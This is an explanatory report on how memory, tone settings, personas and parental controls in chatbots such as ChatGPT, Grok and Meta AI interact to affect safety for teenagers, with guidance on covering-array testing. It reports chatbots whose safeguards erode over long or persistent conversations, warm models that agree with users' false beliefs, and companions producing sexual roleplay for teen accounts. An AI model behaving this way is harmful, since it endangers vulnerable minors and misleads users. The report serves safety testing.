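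Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, ran simulated patients against three models for up to 20 turns and recorded when each model first crossed a boundary, most often by promising that everything would be fine. On average this happened at turn 9.21 when the patient followed a fixed script and at turn 4.64 when the patient adapted to the model's replies. A safety test of two or three messages would miss many of these failures. But the fixed script began with everyday topics and reached the difficult ones gradually, so the later average is partly due to the script's pacing. The difference between the two averages also shows that both the content and the amount of what the user writes affect when a model fails.

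In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) found that with a persistent adversarial user, the share of safe replies from three open models fell from 85–100% at the start to 15–44% about 50 replies later.

A user's earlier refusals can matter too. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026), researchers opened each conversation with a disclosure of suicidal thoughts and had the user decline outside help each time the chatbot recommended it. They counted how many refusals it took before each chatbot stopped recommending help. The number varied by model, with flagship models at both ends of the range. A prompt that produces a hotline number on the first try therefore doesn't show what the chatbot will do after a teenager has refused help three times.

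A filter that interrupts a conversation doesn't necessarily keep it stopped. In one case from *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026), a companion app's filter didn't interrupt a simulated conversation about suicide until turn 18, and the conversation resumed at turn 19.

History can also make replies safer. In May 2026 OpenAI described "safety summaries", short notes about earlier warning signs that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. A model writes the notes, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In OpenAI's tests of difficult cases that spanned several conversations, the summaries improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates, so a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 50% to about 70% or from 20% to about 28%. Because of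 these summaries, two accounts with identical settings can get different replies by design. The announcement doesn't mention parental alerts, so it can't confirm the auditors' theory about them.

### Memory

Saved memories can affect safety as well as personalization, because products often add them to the prompt as a flat list of facts and preferences (*Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, 2026). The model then has to work out which are relevant.

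Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, sent the same harmful requests to five models with and without memories of harmless everyday conversations. They tried five memory systems with each model. An automated judge counted how many replies were harmful:

| Model | Without memory | With memory (range across systems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5–29.3% |
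| GPT-4o mini | 23.1% | 26.8–29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9–24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0–22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4–30.9% |

Every combination did worse with memory. Guo and colleagues argue that the memories make a harmful request look legitimate. In their example, the model has a stored memory that the user likes hiking, and it treats a dangerous request as a question about campfires. To test this, they added harmless conversations on a single theme, such as depression or money trouble. Harmful replies rose mainly for requests related to that theme, which suggests that how closely the memories relate to the request matters more than how many there are.

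The study directly compared memory on and off, but it didn't test ChatGPT's own switch. The researchers used separate memory systems and models that are now old, without an age mode. Their results are a good reason to test the memory switch together with "Reduce sensitive content", but they aren't evidence that the two conflict.

An assistant that remembers a crisis may handle the following weeks badly. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) ran 14,256 simulations based on the chat histories of 22 real people. Each simulation had 60 sessions, and two-thirds included a mental-health crisis halfway through. After the crisis, the assistant often gave advice before the user was ready for it and left out support that clinicians expected, such as following up. The assistant had memory in every simulation, so the study can't show whether it would have done better without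 memory.

Users can change the stored history themselves. After describing symptoms of psychosis, one of Common Sense Media's testers told ChatGPT to forget everything and claimed to have been joking. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to treat such a request as a possible warning sign. OpenAI's announcement of safety summaries doesn't explain whether a request to forget would also delete the summaries.

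### Testing events in different orders

If a setting's effect depends on what happened earlier, testers have to choose the order of events as well as the values of the settings. Consider three events: linking a parent, opening a chat, and turning on a restriction such as Quiet hours, which a teenager can also set before linking. They can happen in six orders:

1. Link, chat, restrict
2. Link, restrict, chat
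3. Chat, link, restrict
4. Chat, restrict, link
5. Restrict, link, chat
6. Restrict, chat, link

Many failures depend only on whether one event came before another. A restriction that reaches only new conversations, for example, will miss any chat opened before it. To test every event before every other, a tester needs only the first order and its reverse, the sixth:

| Required order | Link, chat, restrict | Restrict, chat, link |
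|---|---|---|
| Link before chat | Yes | |
| Chat before link | | Yes |
| Link before restrict | Yes | |
| Restrict before link | | Yes |
| Chat before restrict | Yes | |
| Restrict before chat | | Yes |

One test is not enough, because it covers only three of the six requirements. Two tests are enough for any number of events, because the second can run the events in reverse order, which reverses every pair.

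These two tests form a small sequence covering array. *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing* (Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues, 2012) defines this as a table in which each row lists all the events once, and every possible order of any *t* events appears in at least one row, with or without other events between them. An ordinary covering array covers combinations of values but not their order.

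Pairs aren't always enough. Suppose parental alerts work only if a parent links the accounts, three hours pass, and then the teenager discloses a crisis. A tester treats the wait as an event and runs these two tests:

- Link, disclose, wait
- Wait, disclose, link

Across the two tests, each event comes before every other at least once, but neither test puts the wait between linking and disclosure. Neither would produce an alert, so the tester would wrongly conclude that the feature never works. Covering every order of three events would catch this.

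With only three events, that means running all six orders. The savings come with longer lists, as the tables in NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* show:

| Events | Possible orders | Tests that cover every order of any three |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 6 |
| 5 | 120 | 8 |
| 6 | 720 | 10 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 14 |

Kuhn and colleagues used the method on a laptop system that could fail if someone connected its several devices in the wrong order. They started from a 12-row array for seven events and replaced impossible rows, such as those that ran a scan before opening the application. The tests found several faults that the order of two events couldn't explain, so a pair of reversed tests would have missed them.

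A chatbot tester would need similar adjustments, because a parent can't change a teen's setting before linking, and most teenagers open more than one chat. *Ensuring Reliability through Combinatorial Sequence Coverage* (Raunak, Kuhn and Kacker, 2025) discusses measures that also cover the order in which combinations of values occur. These would suit settings that people repeatedly switch on and off. Each row should also start on a fresh account, or the history from one test could change the result of the next.

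## How personas and tone settings affect safety behaviour

Changing an AI product's tone or persona can also change its safety behaviour, because the same model usually produces both the manner and the substance of a reply. A teenager who asks ChatGPT to be warmer, or picks a different character in Grok, might change what the product refuses or how it responds to a crisis, probably without intending to.

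### How a product creates a persona

The simplest way to set a persona or tone is to add instructions to the prompt. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, analysed 407 system prompts from 62 companies, most of which outsiders had extracted or reconstructed. Some were short fragments about persona or safety that are added to a chatbot's main prompt, for example in voice mode. About 5% of the words concerned safety policy, 3% identity or persona, and 58% tools and procedures. Among lines with emphatic words such as "never" or "critical", 111 dealt with identity or persona and 56 with harmful content.

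These figures show that a persona is often one part of a long document that also contains the safety rules, but they don't show which instructions a model follows. They are also rough, because the classifier that sorted the text was right about only 35 of 48 passages in a check.

A developer can instead train the model further on examples of how the persona should reply. The persona then becomes part of the model, so it is present even when the prompt doesn't mention it.

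A spoken persona may also involve a separate voice model. If that model only reads out text the main model wrote, changing the voice doesn't change the words. Other voice models respond to speech directly and compose the reply themselves, and their safety training may differ from the text model's. Users can't easily tell which design a product has, so safe behaviour in text is weak evidence of safe behaviour in voice.

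### Why manner affects substance

A persona written for casual chat can affect how a model responds to a possible eating disorder. Suppose a developer expects users to talk about gossip and homework, and writes the persona "You are a loyal friend who never judges and keeps it short." Then a 15-year-old mentions having eaten nothing for two days. "Never judges" makes the model less likely to call this dangerous, "loyal" makes it less likely to suggest telling a parent, and "keeps it short" leaves less room for a helpline number.

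OpenAI's ranking of instructions may not prevent this, because "keeps it short" doesn't obviously conflict with any safety rule.

Training can have a similar effect. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, point out that people often soften difficult truths to protect a relationship. Friendly language may therefore often appear alongside agreement in the human writing that models learn from, and a developer who trains a model to sound friendlier may also make it more likely to agree with users.

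### Measuring how two settings interact

A persona might weaken an age mode, strengthen it or leave it unchanged. To tell which, a tester needs to measure the statistical interaction between the two settings. This is the effect of one setting when the other is on, minus its effect when the other is off:

interaction = (*y*₁₁ − *y*₀₁) − (*y*₁₀ − *y*₀₀)

Here *y* is the measured result, such as the share of harmful requests that a model refuses. The first subscript is 1 if setting A is on and 0 if it is off, and the second is the same for setting B. If the interaction is zero, the combined effect of the two settings is the sum of their separate effects.

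All four numbers come from an experiment in Litvak (2026), *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface*. Google's Gemini 3 Flash acted as an email assistant that had to decide whether to proceed with the links in each message or block them. Some messages were phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving away passwords or other sensitive information. Litvak measured recall, the share of phishing emails that the model blocked.

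Litvak varied two pieces of text independently. One was the system prompt, which sets the assistant's standing role, and the other was the user prompt, which contains the task wording and the email. Each was either neutral or focused on security:

| | Neutral task wording | Security task wording | Effect of security wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral system prompt | 52.8% | 67.4% | +14.6 points |
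| Security system prompt | 98.5% | 85.7% | −12.8 points |

Security wording in the task raised the assistant's phishing detection rate by 14.6 percentage points when the system prompt was neutral, but lowered it by 12.8 points when the system prompt already focused on security, an interaction of −27.4 points. Out of every 1,000 phishing emails, the assistant would miss 15 with the security system prompt alone and 143 when the task also contained security wording.

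The task wording raised recall by an average of 0.9 points across the two system prompts, so a tester who looked only at that average would have wrongly concluded that the wording hardly mattered.

Part of the −27.4 interaction is unavoidable, because recall can't exceed 100%. If the separate gains had added up, recall with both would have been 52.8 + 14.6 + 45.7 = 113.1%, so even perfect recall would have given an interaction of −13.1. But that limit can't explain why recall fell from 98.5% to 85.7%.

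The older Gemini 2.5 Flash had an even larger interaction of −30.7 points, though the limit accounts for 23.8 of those points. Adding the security wording to the security system prompt lowered the model's recall by only 4.7 points.

Litvak doesn't report how many legitimate emails each of the four combinations blocked. The security system prompt may have reached 98.5% partly by blocking more email overall, so we can't tell from these results which combination would be best for a real inbox.

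The experiment is good evidence that two safety instructions can work against each other even when both push in the same direction. It provides no evidence about age modes, because neither instruction mentioned age, the model made a single block-or-proceed decision about each email, and there was no teenager or conversation. An age mode could interact with a persona in either direction, or not at all.

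A statistical interaction also isn't necessarily an interaction failure. The assistant missed some phishing emails under all four combinations, though the number varied.

### Experiments on warmth

Ibrahim and colleagues ran the experiments that come closest to testing a tone setting. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style without changing its content. They then used the rewritten replies to train GPT-4o and four open models of different sizes from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

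The researchers compared each warm model with its original on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Errors rose on all four sets, by 4.9 points on general knowledge and by 8.6 on medicine. The average increase was 7.4 points. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, so a reader who sees only the abstract would get a much larger figure.)

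The increase depended on what else the user had written:

| The user's message | Extra errors by the warm models |
|---|---|
| A question only | 7.4 points |
| A question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| A question and admiration for the model | 5.2 points |
| A question and a false belief | 11 points |
| A question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

The first two rows show a statistical interaction between the model's warmth and the user's sadness. Warmth added 11.9 points of error when the user expressed sadness and 7.4 when they did not, a difference of about 4.5 points. In the paper's example, a user who feels down suggests that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects the user, while the warm one sympathizes and agrees.

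Retraining can damage a model in ways unrelated to warmth, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways too, but the comparison makes it unlikely that retraining alone caused the warm models' errors.

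They also added the warmth instructions to the system prompt of the same three models without retraining, which is closer to how a product might apply a tone setting. The effects were smaller and less consistent, but when the user stated a false belief, performance fell by up to 14 points on the Qwen model and 12 on the larger Llama.

All five models are now old, and the main tests used questions with known answers. The researchers found early signs that warm models also affirm users too readily when giving personal advice. They didn't test responses to a suicidal user or vary an age mode.

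### ChatGPT's tone controls for teenagers

ChatGPT has had controls for warmth and enthusiasm since December 2025. Tech Digest reports that users can set each to "More", "Less" or "Default", and can choose a preset tone such as Professional, Candid or Quirky. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update after users complained that ChatGPT flattered them too much, then made GPT-5 warmer after others complained that it was cold.

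Teenagers can also change ChatGPT's tone settings. When ChatGPT for Teens launched in August 2026, Common Sense Media published a screenshot from a teen account linked to a parent, with parental controls active. It showed that the teen could choose a "friendly" style and turn up the warmth and enthusiasm. None of the eleven parental controls covers tone, so a parent who objects to a warm chatbot can't lock the warmth setting at "Less".

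The under-18 rules that OpenAI tightened at the same launch bar ChatGPT from implying that it has feelings. They also rule out terms of endearment, according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). OpenAI says the rules are meant to reduce emotional dependence and the tendency to treat ChatGPT as human. Allison Mishkin, OpenAI's head of child development, told Fortune (2026) that the company had looked for cues that might lead a teenager to develop a relationship with the model.

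The rules and the tone controls can both apply to the same sentence. A warm reply to a teenager's bad news might begin "I'm so glad you told me", which is an ordinary courtesy but also implies a feeling. "Thank you for telling me" is nearly as warm and avoids the problem. With warmth set to "More", the model has to make this kind of choice more often and has more chances to get it wrong.

A reply can also follow every rule and still encourage attachment. Common Sense Media argues that a warm voice can affect a teenager emotionally whatever the model has been told to say about itself. OpenAI says the customization options make ChatGPT feel personal "without blurring the line between a useful tool and a human relationship".

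Neither OpenAI nor Common Sense Media has published a test of how tone settings affect safety for users under 18. OpenAI now includes under-18 evaluations in the technical reports it releases with its models. Its announcement of these evaluations lists self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and services, and sexual content, but not emotional dependence. It also doesn't mention testing different tone settings, and Common Sense Media's later audit didn't cover them.

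The warmth experiments give a reason to run such a test. The warm models made the most extra errors when users expressed an emotion alongside a false belief, and a miserable teenager who believes a three-day fast is safe fits that pattern. But OpenAI may produce warmth differently, and ChatGPT's extra caution about unhealthy dieting could cancel the effect.

### Grok's companions in Kids Mode

Grok's companions are a more extreme version of a persona. They are animated characters with their own voices and personalities, and some are built for sexual roleplay with adults.

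The Grok app restricted teenagers to one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. The restriction mostly seems to have held in short conversations. But Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that in long conversations with Kids Mode on, Good Rudi took part in simulated relationships and sexual roleplay. It eventually began replying in the voices of the adult companions, with explicit content that should have been available only from them.

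The change of voice suggests that the app limited which companions a teenager could select without putting the same limit on what the selected companion could produce. If a feature gate had blocked the adult voices on teen accounts, nothing in the conversation could have brought them back.

The companions also responded badly to signs of distress. When testers on teen accounts shared worrying feelings, the companions often offered more companionship instead of suggesting a parent, a counsellor or a crisis line. One replied, "We'll find the colors together." When a tester asked a companion to talk all night, it agreed at once. Both replies suit a character meant to keep the user company, which makes this kind of persona risky for a teenager who needs outside help.

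The personas may not have caused these failures. Grok's ordinary chat also missed all but the most explicit mentions of self-harm, and it produced harmful replies with Kids Mode on. Long conversations can weaken a model's safeguards even without a persona. Common Sense Media didn't publish failure rates for each combination of settings, so nobody can use its results to calculate how the settings interact.

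A follow-up study could run the same long script with Good Rudi and with the default chat, each with Kids Mode on and off. All four combinations should be possible because adult accounts also have Good Rudi. If only Good Rudi drifted, the companion would be the likely cause. If the default chat drifted just as far, conversation length would be a better explanation.

### Celebrity voices on Meta AI

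Meta had a similar problem in 2025 with its main assistant, Meta AI, which could speak in the voices of celebrities such as Judi Dench, Kristen Bell and John Cena. The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) describes hundreds of test conversations with Meta AI and user-created characters. People familiar with the contracts told the newspaper that Meta had promised not to use the celebrities' voices in sexually explicit conversations.

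When the tests began in January 2025, Meta AI engaged in sexual roleplay with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, even if the tester began by stating an age and school grade. It often refused or changed the subject at first, but these refusals regularly did not last. The Journal found the same behaviour with the celebrity voices, including in conversations with users who said they were minors.

The tests don't show that a celebrity voice made Meta AI less safe. The default voice also produced sexual content, and the Journal reports that the celebrity voices did so no less readily, without giving rates for either. A more likely cause is a rule that covered every voice. People familiar with the decision said Meta had exempted romantic roleplay from its ban on explicit content to make its chatbots more engaging. In late 2024 Meta decided to bar registered teen accounts from user-created characters,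 but it still let everyone aged 13 and over use its own assistant, which was capable of the same roleplay.

Meta called the tests manipulative and unrepresentative, and a spokesman described the scenario as "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical". The Journal's tests can't show how often teenagers have such conversations, so the objection is fair on that point. But it is a weak defence of the safeguard, which should work for an account registered to a 13-year-old even if the user is persistent.

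Meta nevertheless blocked sexual roleplay with Meta AI on accounts registered to minors and sharply limited explicit audio in the celebrity voices. In tests shortly before publication, Meta AI still often allowed romantic scenarios with users who said they were underage, presumably because the new block depended on the age registered to the account.

More restrictions followed, most of them on Meta's AI characters:

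- After Reuters reported in August 2025 that some characters had held romantic conversations with minors, Meta overhauled its policies. eWeek's *Meta Rolls Out New AI Parental Controls Amid Rising Concerns* reports that teenagers could then use only a limited set of characters, focused on topics such as education, sports and hobbies.
- In October 2025 Mosseri and Wang (2025), in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, announced that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' one-on-one chats with characters. Parents would also be able to block individual characters but not turn off Meta AI, according to Fortune (2025).
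- In January 2026 Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to all its characters while it built a new version. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* notes that this included people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta suspected of being teenagers. Meta gave no date for the characters' return, Fortune (2026) reported.
- In October 2026 Meta added supervision to the Meta AI app. Parents can see the topics their children ask about but not the conversations, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app*.

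Suspending the characters left teenagers with access to Meta AI, the assistant that had failed on the 13-year-olds' accounts. Meta says the assistant now has age-appropriate protections. Removing the characters may well reduce attachment to them, but it can't show whether those protections work in every voice Meta AI offers.

### When a persona is harmless or helpful

Most people who choose a persona want a more pleasant or useful chatbot, and some evidence suggests they can have one without losing the main safeguards. Ibrahim and colleagues tested their warm models on AdvBench, a standard set of openly harmful requests, and found that the models refused about as often as the originals. The warm models also did about as well on tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model's knowledge score dropped.

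This is reassuring about obviously dangerous requests, but less so about a sad user with a false belief, where the harm comes from agreeing too easily and a refusal may not be the right response. A company that checked only refusals would have concluded that the warm models were safe.

A persona can also improve safety. In the phishing experiment, the security-focused system prompt raised recall from 52.8% to 98.5% when the task wording was neutral. Study mode's tutoring instructions work in much the same way.

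Some warmth probably helps a teenager in distress. A curt reply with a hotline number may be accurate but end the conversation before the teenager has told anyone what is wrong. The cold models' lower error rates don't settle whether warmth helps here, because the test questions didn't involve persuading someone to seek help. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. They leave open whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty.

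### Which combinations still need a test

Several common claims about personas and age protections depend on experiments that varied only one of the two settings, or on audits that varied both without publishing rates:

| Claim | What the evidence varied | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| More warmth weakens ChatGPT's under-18 protections | Warmth, in other models | Any test with the age mode |
| ChatGPT's under-18 rules prevent attachment at every warmth setting | Neither setting | Tests of both |
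| A companion weakens Grok's Kids Mode | Both settings | Failure rates for each combination |
| A celebrity voice weakens Meta AI's protections for minors | Voices and stated ages | Matched prompts and failure rates |

The first claim would be fairly easy to test. A tester could send the same crisis prompts from adult and teen accounts, with warmth on "Default" and on "More", and count how many replies include a crisis resource. Suppose the adult accounts score 80% with default warmth and 70% with more, while the teen accounts score 95% with default warmth. The meaning of the test then depends on the fourth number (all these figures are invented):

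| Teen accounts with more warmth | Effect of warmth on teen accounts | Interaction | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | −2 points | +8 points | The age mode prevents most of the loss |
| 85% | −10 points | 0 | Warmth costs teens and adults the same |
| 75% | −20 points | −10 points | Warmth costs teens more |

In the middle row the interaction is zero, but a teenager who raises the warmth setting is still less likely to get a crisis resource, so a company should look at the teen accounts' own score as well as the interaction.

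Adult and teen accounts also differ in more than one protection, so this test couldn't identify which part of the age mode was responsible. To find out, a tester could use only linked teen accounts and vary both warmth and "Reduce sensitive content", where the parent can turn that setting off. Prompts about extreme dieting would suit this test because the setting covers that subject and a warm model might be more likely to go along with the teenager's plan.

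## Choosing which combinations to test

Testing whether warmth weakens ChatGPT's age mode takes only four combinations, because it involves two settings with two values each. But a tester often doesn't know which settings will interact. Trying every configuration of ChatGPT's eleven parental controls would take at least 2,048 tests. Software testers have a method that covers every pair of values in seven tests, or every set of three in twelve.

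### Building a test model

A test model lists the settings to vary, the values to try for each, and the combinations to leave out. A tester can build one in four steps:

1. List the settings, including ones that aren't on the settings page. The Quiet hours failure came to light only because testers varied the device's time zone.
2. Group options that exclude one another. Kuhn and colleagues give the example of an Android configuration file with 35 options, which turn out to be the values of just nine settings. ChatGPT's "More", "Less" and "Default" are likewise three values of one warmth setting.
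3. Choose a few values for each setting. A schedule has far too many possible values, so testers divide the range into parts in which the product should behave the same way. They also test the boundaries, where mistakes are common. If Quiet hours start at 10 p.m., good test times include 9:59, 10:00 and 10:01.
4. Record the constraints, which are combinations that the product doesn't allow or that the team has decided not to test.

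How a tester divides up the settings affects what the tests guarantee. Suppose a product has an age mode and offers four characters at three levels of warmth. If the tester treats character and warmth as one persona setting with twelve values, covering every pair takes 24 tests, because each persona must be tested with the age mode on and off. If character and warmth are separate settings, 12 tests can cover every pair, but a particular character at a particular warmth may never be tested with the age mode on. *M³-Test* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, makes the same point about tests that alter both the image and the question.

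The model below covers the eleven parental controls. It gives each one two values and treats them all as independent. A minus sign means the default, and a plus sign means a change from it:

| Column | Setting | − | + |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reduce sensitive content | On | Off |
| B | Improve the model for everyone | On | Off |
| C | Reference saved memories | On | Off |
| D | Health | On | Off |
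| E | Codex network access | On | Off |
| F | Cloud browser | On | Off |
| G | Voice Mode | On | Off |
| H | Image generation | On | Off |
| I | Study mode | Off | On |
| J | Study hours | Off | Scheduled for the time of the test |
| K | Quiet hours | Off | Scheduled for later that day |

### Covering every pair and every triple

In a covering array, each row is a test and each column is a setting. The array has *t*-way coverage if, for every group of *t* settings, every combination of their values occurs in at least one row.

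Eleven settings with two values each form 55 pairs. Each pair has four combinations of values, for a total of 220 value pairs. The settings also form 165 sets of three, each with eight combinations, for a total of 1,320 value triples. Testing a single configuration covers 55 value pairs and 165 value triples. Common Sense Media left its linked accounts at the defaults for most of its ChatGPT audit, so most of that testing covered a quarter of the value pairs and an eighth of the triples.

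Seven rows are enough to cover all 220 pairs. In the first row, every setting has a minus. Each setting then has a plus in four of the other six rows, and no two settings have the same four. There are 15 such sets of four, and the example needs only 11. Any two sets share at least two rows, so any two settings have a plus together in at least one row. Each set also includes a row that the other lacks, which gives the two mixed combinations, and the first row gives the pair of minuses. Six rows can cover all pairs for at most ten settings, so eleven settings need seven.

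For triples, testers can use a twelve-row array that the statisticians Robin Plackett and J. P. Burman published in 1946. The first row is + + − + + + − − − + −. Each of the next ten rows moves the signs one place to the right and brings the last sign round to the front. The twelfth row is all minuses, which here is the default configuration:

| Row | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
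| 1 | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − |
| 2 | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + |
| 3 | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − |
| 4 | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − | − |
| 5 | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + | − |
| 6 | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + | + |
| 7 | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + | + |
| 8 | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | − | + |
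| 9 | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | + | − |
| 10 | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + | + |
| 11 | + | − | + | + | + | − | − | − | + | − | + |
| 12 | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − | − |

To check one triple by hand, take Reduce sensitive content (A), saved memories (C) and Voice Mode (G):

| A | C | G | Rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | 12 |
| − | − | + | 4, 6 |
| − | + | − | 5, 10 |
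| − | + | + | 2 |
| + | − | − | 1, 8 |
| + | − | + | 7 |
| + | + | − | 11 |
| + | + | + | 3, 9 |

All eight combinations occur. A short program can check the other 164 sets of three columns, but there is also a proof that covers them all. It relies on the fact that any two columns of the array contain each of their four combinations exactly three times.

1. Take any three columns *X*, *Y* and *Z*, and suppose + + + occurs *n* times. Since + + occurs three times in *X* and *Y*, + + − must occur 3 − *n* times. Each further change of sign switches the count between *n* and 3 − *n*. Four of the eight combinations therefore occur *n* times, and the other four occur 3 − *n* times.
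2. A combination can be missing only if *n* is 0 or 3. In that case, *Z* depends entirely on *X* and *Y*: it is always their product, or always the opposite of their product.
3. Now take a fourth column, *W*, and count each plus as 1 and each minus as −1. Columns *X* and *Y* divide the rows into four groups of three: + +, + −, − + and − −. Let *w*₁, *w*₂, *w*₃ and *w*₄ be the sums of *W* in those groups.
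4. *W* has as many pluses as minuses, both overall and within the plus rows and minus rows of *X*, *Y* and *Z*. This gives four equations:
   - *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ + *w*₄ = 0
   - *w*₁ + *w*₂ − *w*₃ − *w*₄ = 0
   - *w*₁ − *w*₂ + *w*₃ − *w*₄ = 0
   - *w*₁ − *w*₂ − *w*₃ + *w*₄ = 0
5. Adding them gives 4*w*₁ = 0. But *w*₁ is the sum of three odd numbers, so it can't be zero. No combination can be missing.

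An array needs at least twelve rows to cover every combination of values for any three of the eleven settings. The rows where Voice Mode is on must cover every pair of values of the other ten settings, which takes at least six rows, and so must the rows where it is off.

### Adding a constraint

Suppose OpenAI stopped parents from scheduling Study hours while Study mode is on, since the schedule would add nothing. Rows 5, 6 and 9 have a plus for both settings, so a tester could no longer run them.

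Deleting rows 5, 6 and 9 would be a mistake, because they also contain combinations that the product still allows. The constraint removes 18 triples and leaves 1,302 to cover, and the array would miss 177 of those without the three rows. Turning Study hours off in these rows isn't enough either, because only three other rows would then have it on, and three rows can't hold all four combinations of two other settings.

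The following changes repair the array:

| Row | Change |
|---|---|
| 5, 6 and 9 | Change Study hours from + to − |
| 2, 3 and 12 | Change Study hours from − to + |
| 13 (new) | Study mode and Study hours −, everything else + |
| 14 (new) | Everything − |

In the first twelve rows, exactly one of the two study settings is now on. The six rows with Study mode on cover every pair of the other nine settings, and so do the six with Study hours on. The two new rows cover the cases where both study settings are off.

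The minimum is fourteen tests, because covering all pairs of nine settings takes six tests, the two groups of six can't overlap, and the cases with both off need two more. The constraint leaves fewer triples to cover but requires more tests. A constraint can also reduce the number of tests. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, covering all pairs for five components of a computer system takes ten tests, but only nine once the tester rules out running Internet Explorer on anything but Windows.

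Constraints can also hide a failure. Testers should check that the product rejects the combinations it is supposed to reject, but an array that leaves those combinations out doesn't cover this. They can add a separate test that tries to turn on both study settings.

### Masking

Masking occurs when one part of a test stops another part from running. *Combinatorial Robustness Testing with Negative Test Cases* (Fögen and Lichter, 2019) gives the example of a registration form with fields for title, given name and family name. If a tester enters "123" as the family name, the form may return an error before it checks whether the title suits the given name. The test then checks only one of the three fields it appears to cover.

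Quiet hours would cause the same problem in the twelve-row array if the plus sign meant they were in force during the test. Six of the twelve rows would then test only the block. The other six would still cover every pair of the remaining ten settings, but only 660 of their 960 triples. The tester's log would list twelve completed tests, with nothing to indicate that 300 triples were missing. Quiet hours are therefore scheduled for later in the day in the model.

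A content filter can hide failures too. If it blocks a prompt, testers don't learn what the model would have said, and a bad reply might appear as soon as someone loosens the filter. Testers should therefore record which part of the product decided each result, then find another way to test whatever the filter kept them from testing.

Fögen and Lichter recommend separate sets of tests for valid and invalid inputs. Every invalid value or combination should appear in at least one test, and no test should contain more than one. Similarly, a tester could run the main array with nothing blocking the conversation and test each block separately. The separate tests may need their own combinations, such as Quiet hours with the device's time zone.

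### Generating an array

Few products have exactly eleven settings with two values each, so testers usually generate arrays with software. Yu Lei and colleagues published one widely used algorithm, IPOG, in 2008. To cover pairs, it works as follows:

1. Write out every combination of the first two settings.
2. Add a third setting as a new column. Go down the rows and give each one the value that covers the most new pairs.
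3. If any pairs are still missing, put them in cells that could take either value, or add rows for them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each remaining setting.

For triples, the algorithm starts with every combination of the first three settings and counts triples instead of pairs. If some combinations are forbidden, it also rejects any value that would create one.

Here is the result for pairs with four settings:

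| Row | Memory | Voice | Images | Study mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | Off | Off | Off |
| 2 | Off | On | On | On |
| 3 | On | Off | On | Off |
| 4 | On | On | Off | On |
| 5 | Either | Off | Either | On |
| 6 | Either | On | Either | Off |

The first three settings fit into four rows. When Study mode is added, none of those rows has Voice off with Study mode on, or Voice on with Study mode off, so the algorithm adds rows 5 and 6. Five rows would have been enough for four settings, but the algorithm chooses the best value for one row at a time and doesn't revisit earlier choices. Kuhn and colleagues print a 13-row array that covers all triples of ten settings, while the Plackett-Burman array covers eleven settings in twelve rows. An extra row or two rarely matters if the software produces the array in seconds.

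*An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists ACTS and PICT among the available generators. ACTS is free from NIST and accepts constraints. It can cover combinations of two to six settings, according to NIST's project page *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* (last updated June 2024). PICT is an open-source tool from Microsoft.

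The number of tests grows slowly as settings are added but quickly as *t*, the number of settings tested in combination, rises. For *n* settings with *v* values each, it is roughly proportional to *vᵗ* log *n*. Kuhn and colleagues describe a panel of 34 switches with 17 billion arrangements, for which 33 tests cover every triple and 85 cover every set of four. Their Android example has nine settings with three to five values each, which allow 172,800 configurations. Covering every pair takes 29 tests, every triple 137, and every set of four 625.

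A tester can use a larger *t* for some settings than for others. ACTS supports this, so a tester might cover every four-way combination among the settings most likely to affect a crisis reply, and only pairs for the rest.

### How many conditions trigger a failure

Covering pairs or triples makes sense only if most failures depend on two or three settings. To check this, NIST researchers went through records of real failures and counted how many conditions had to be true together to trigger each one.

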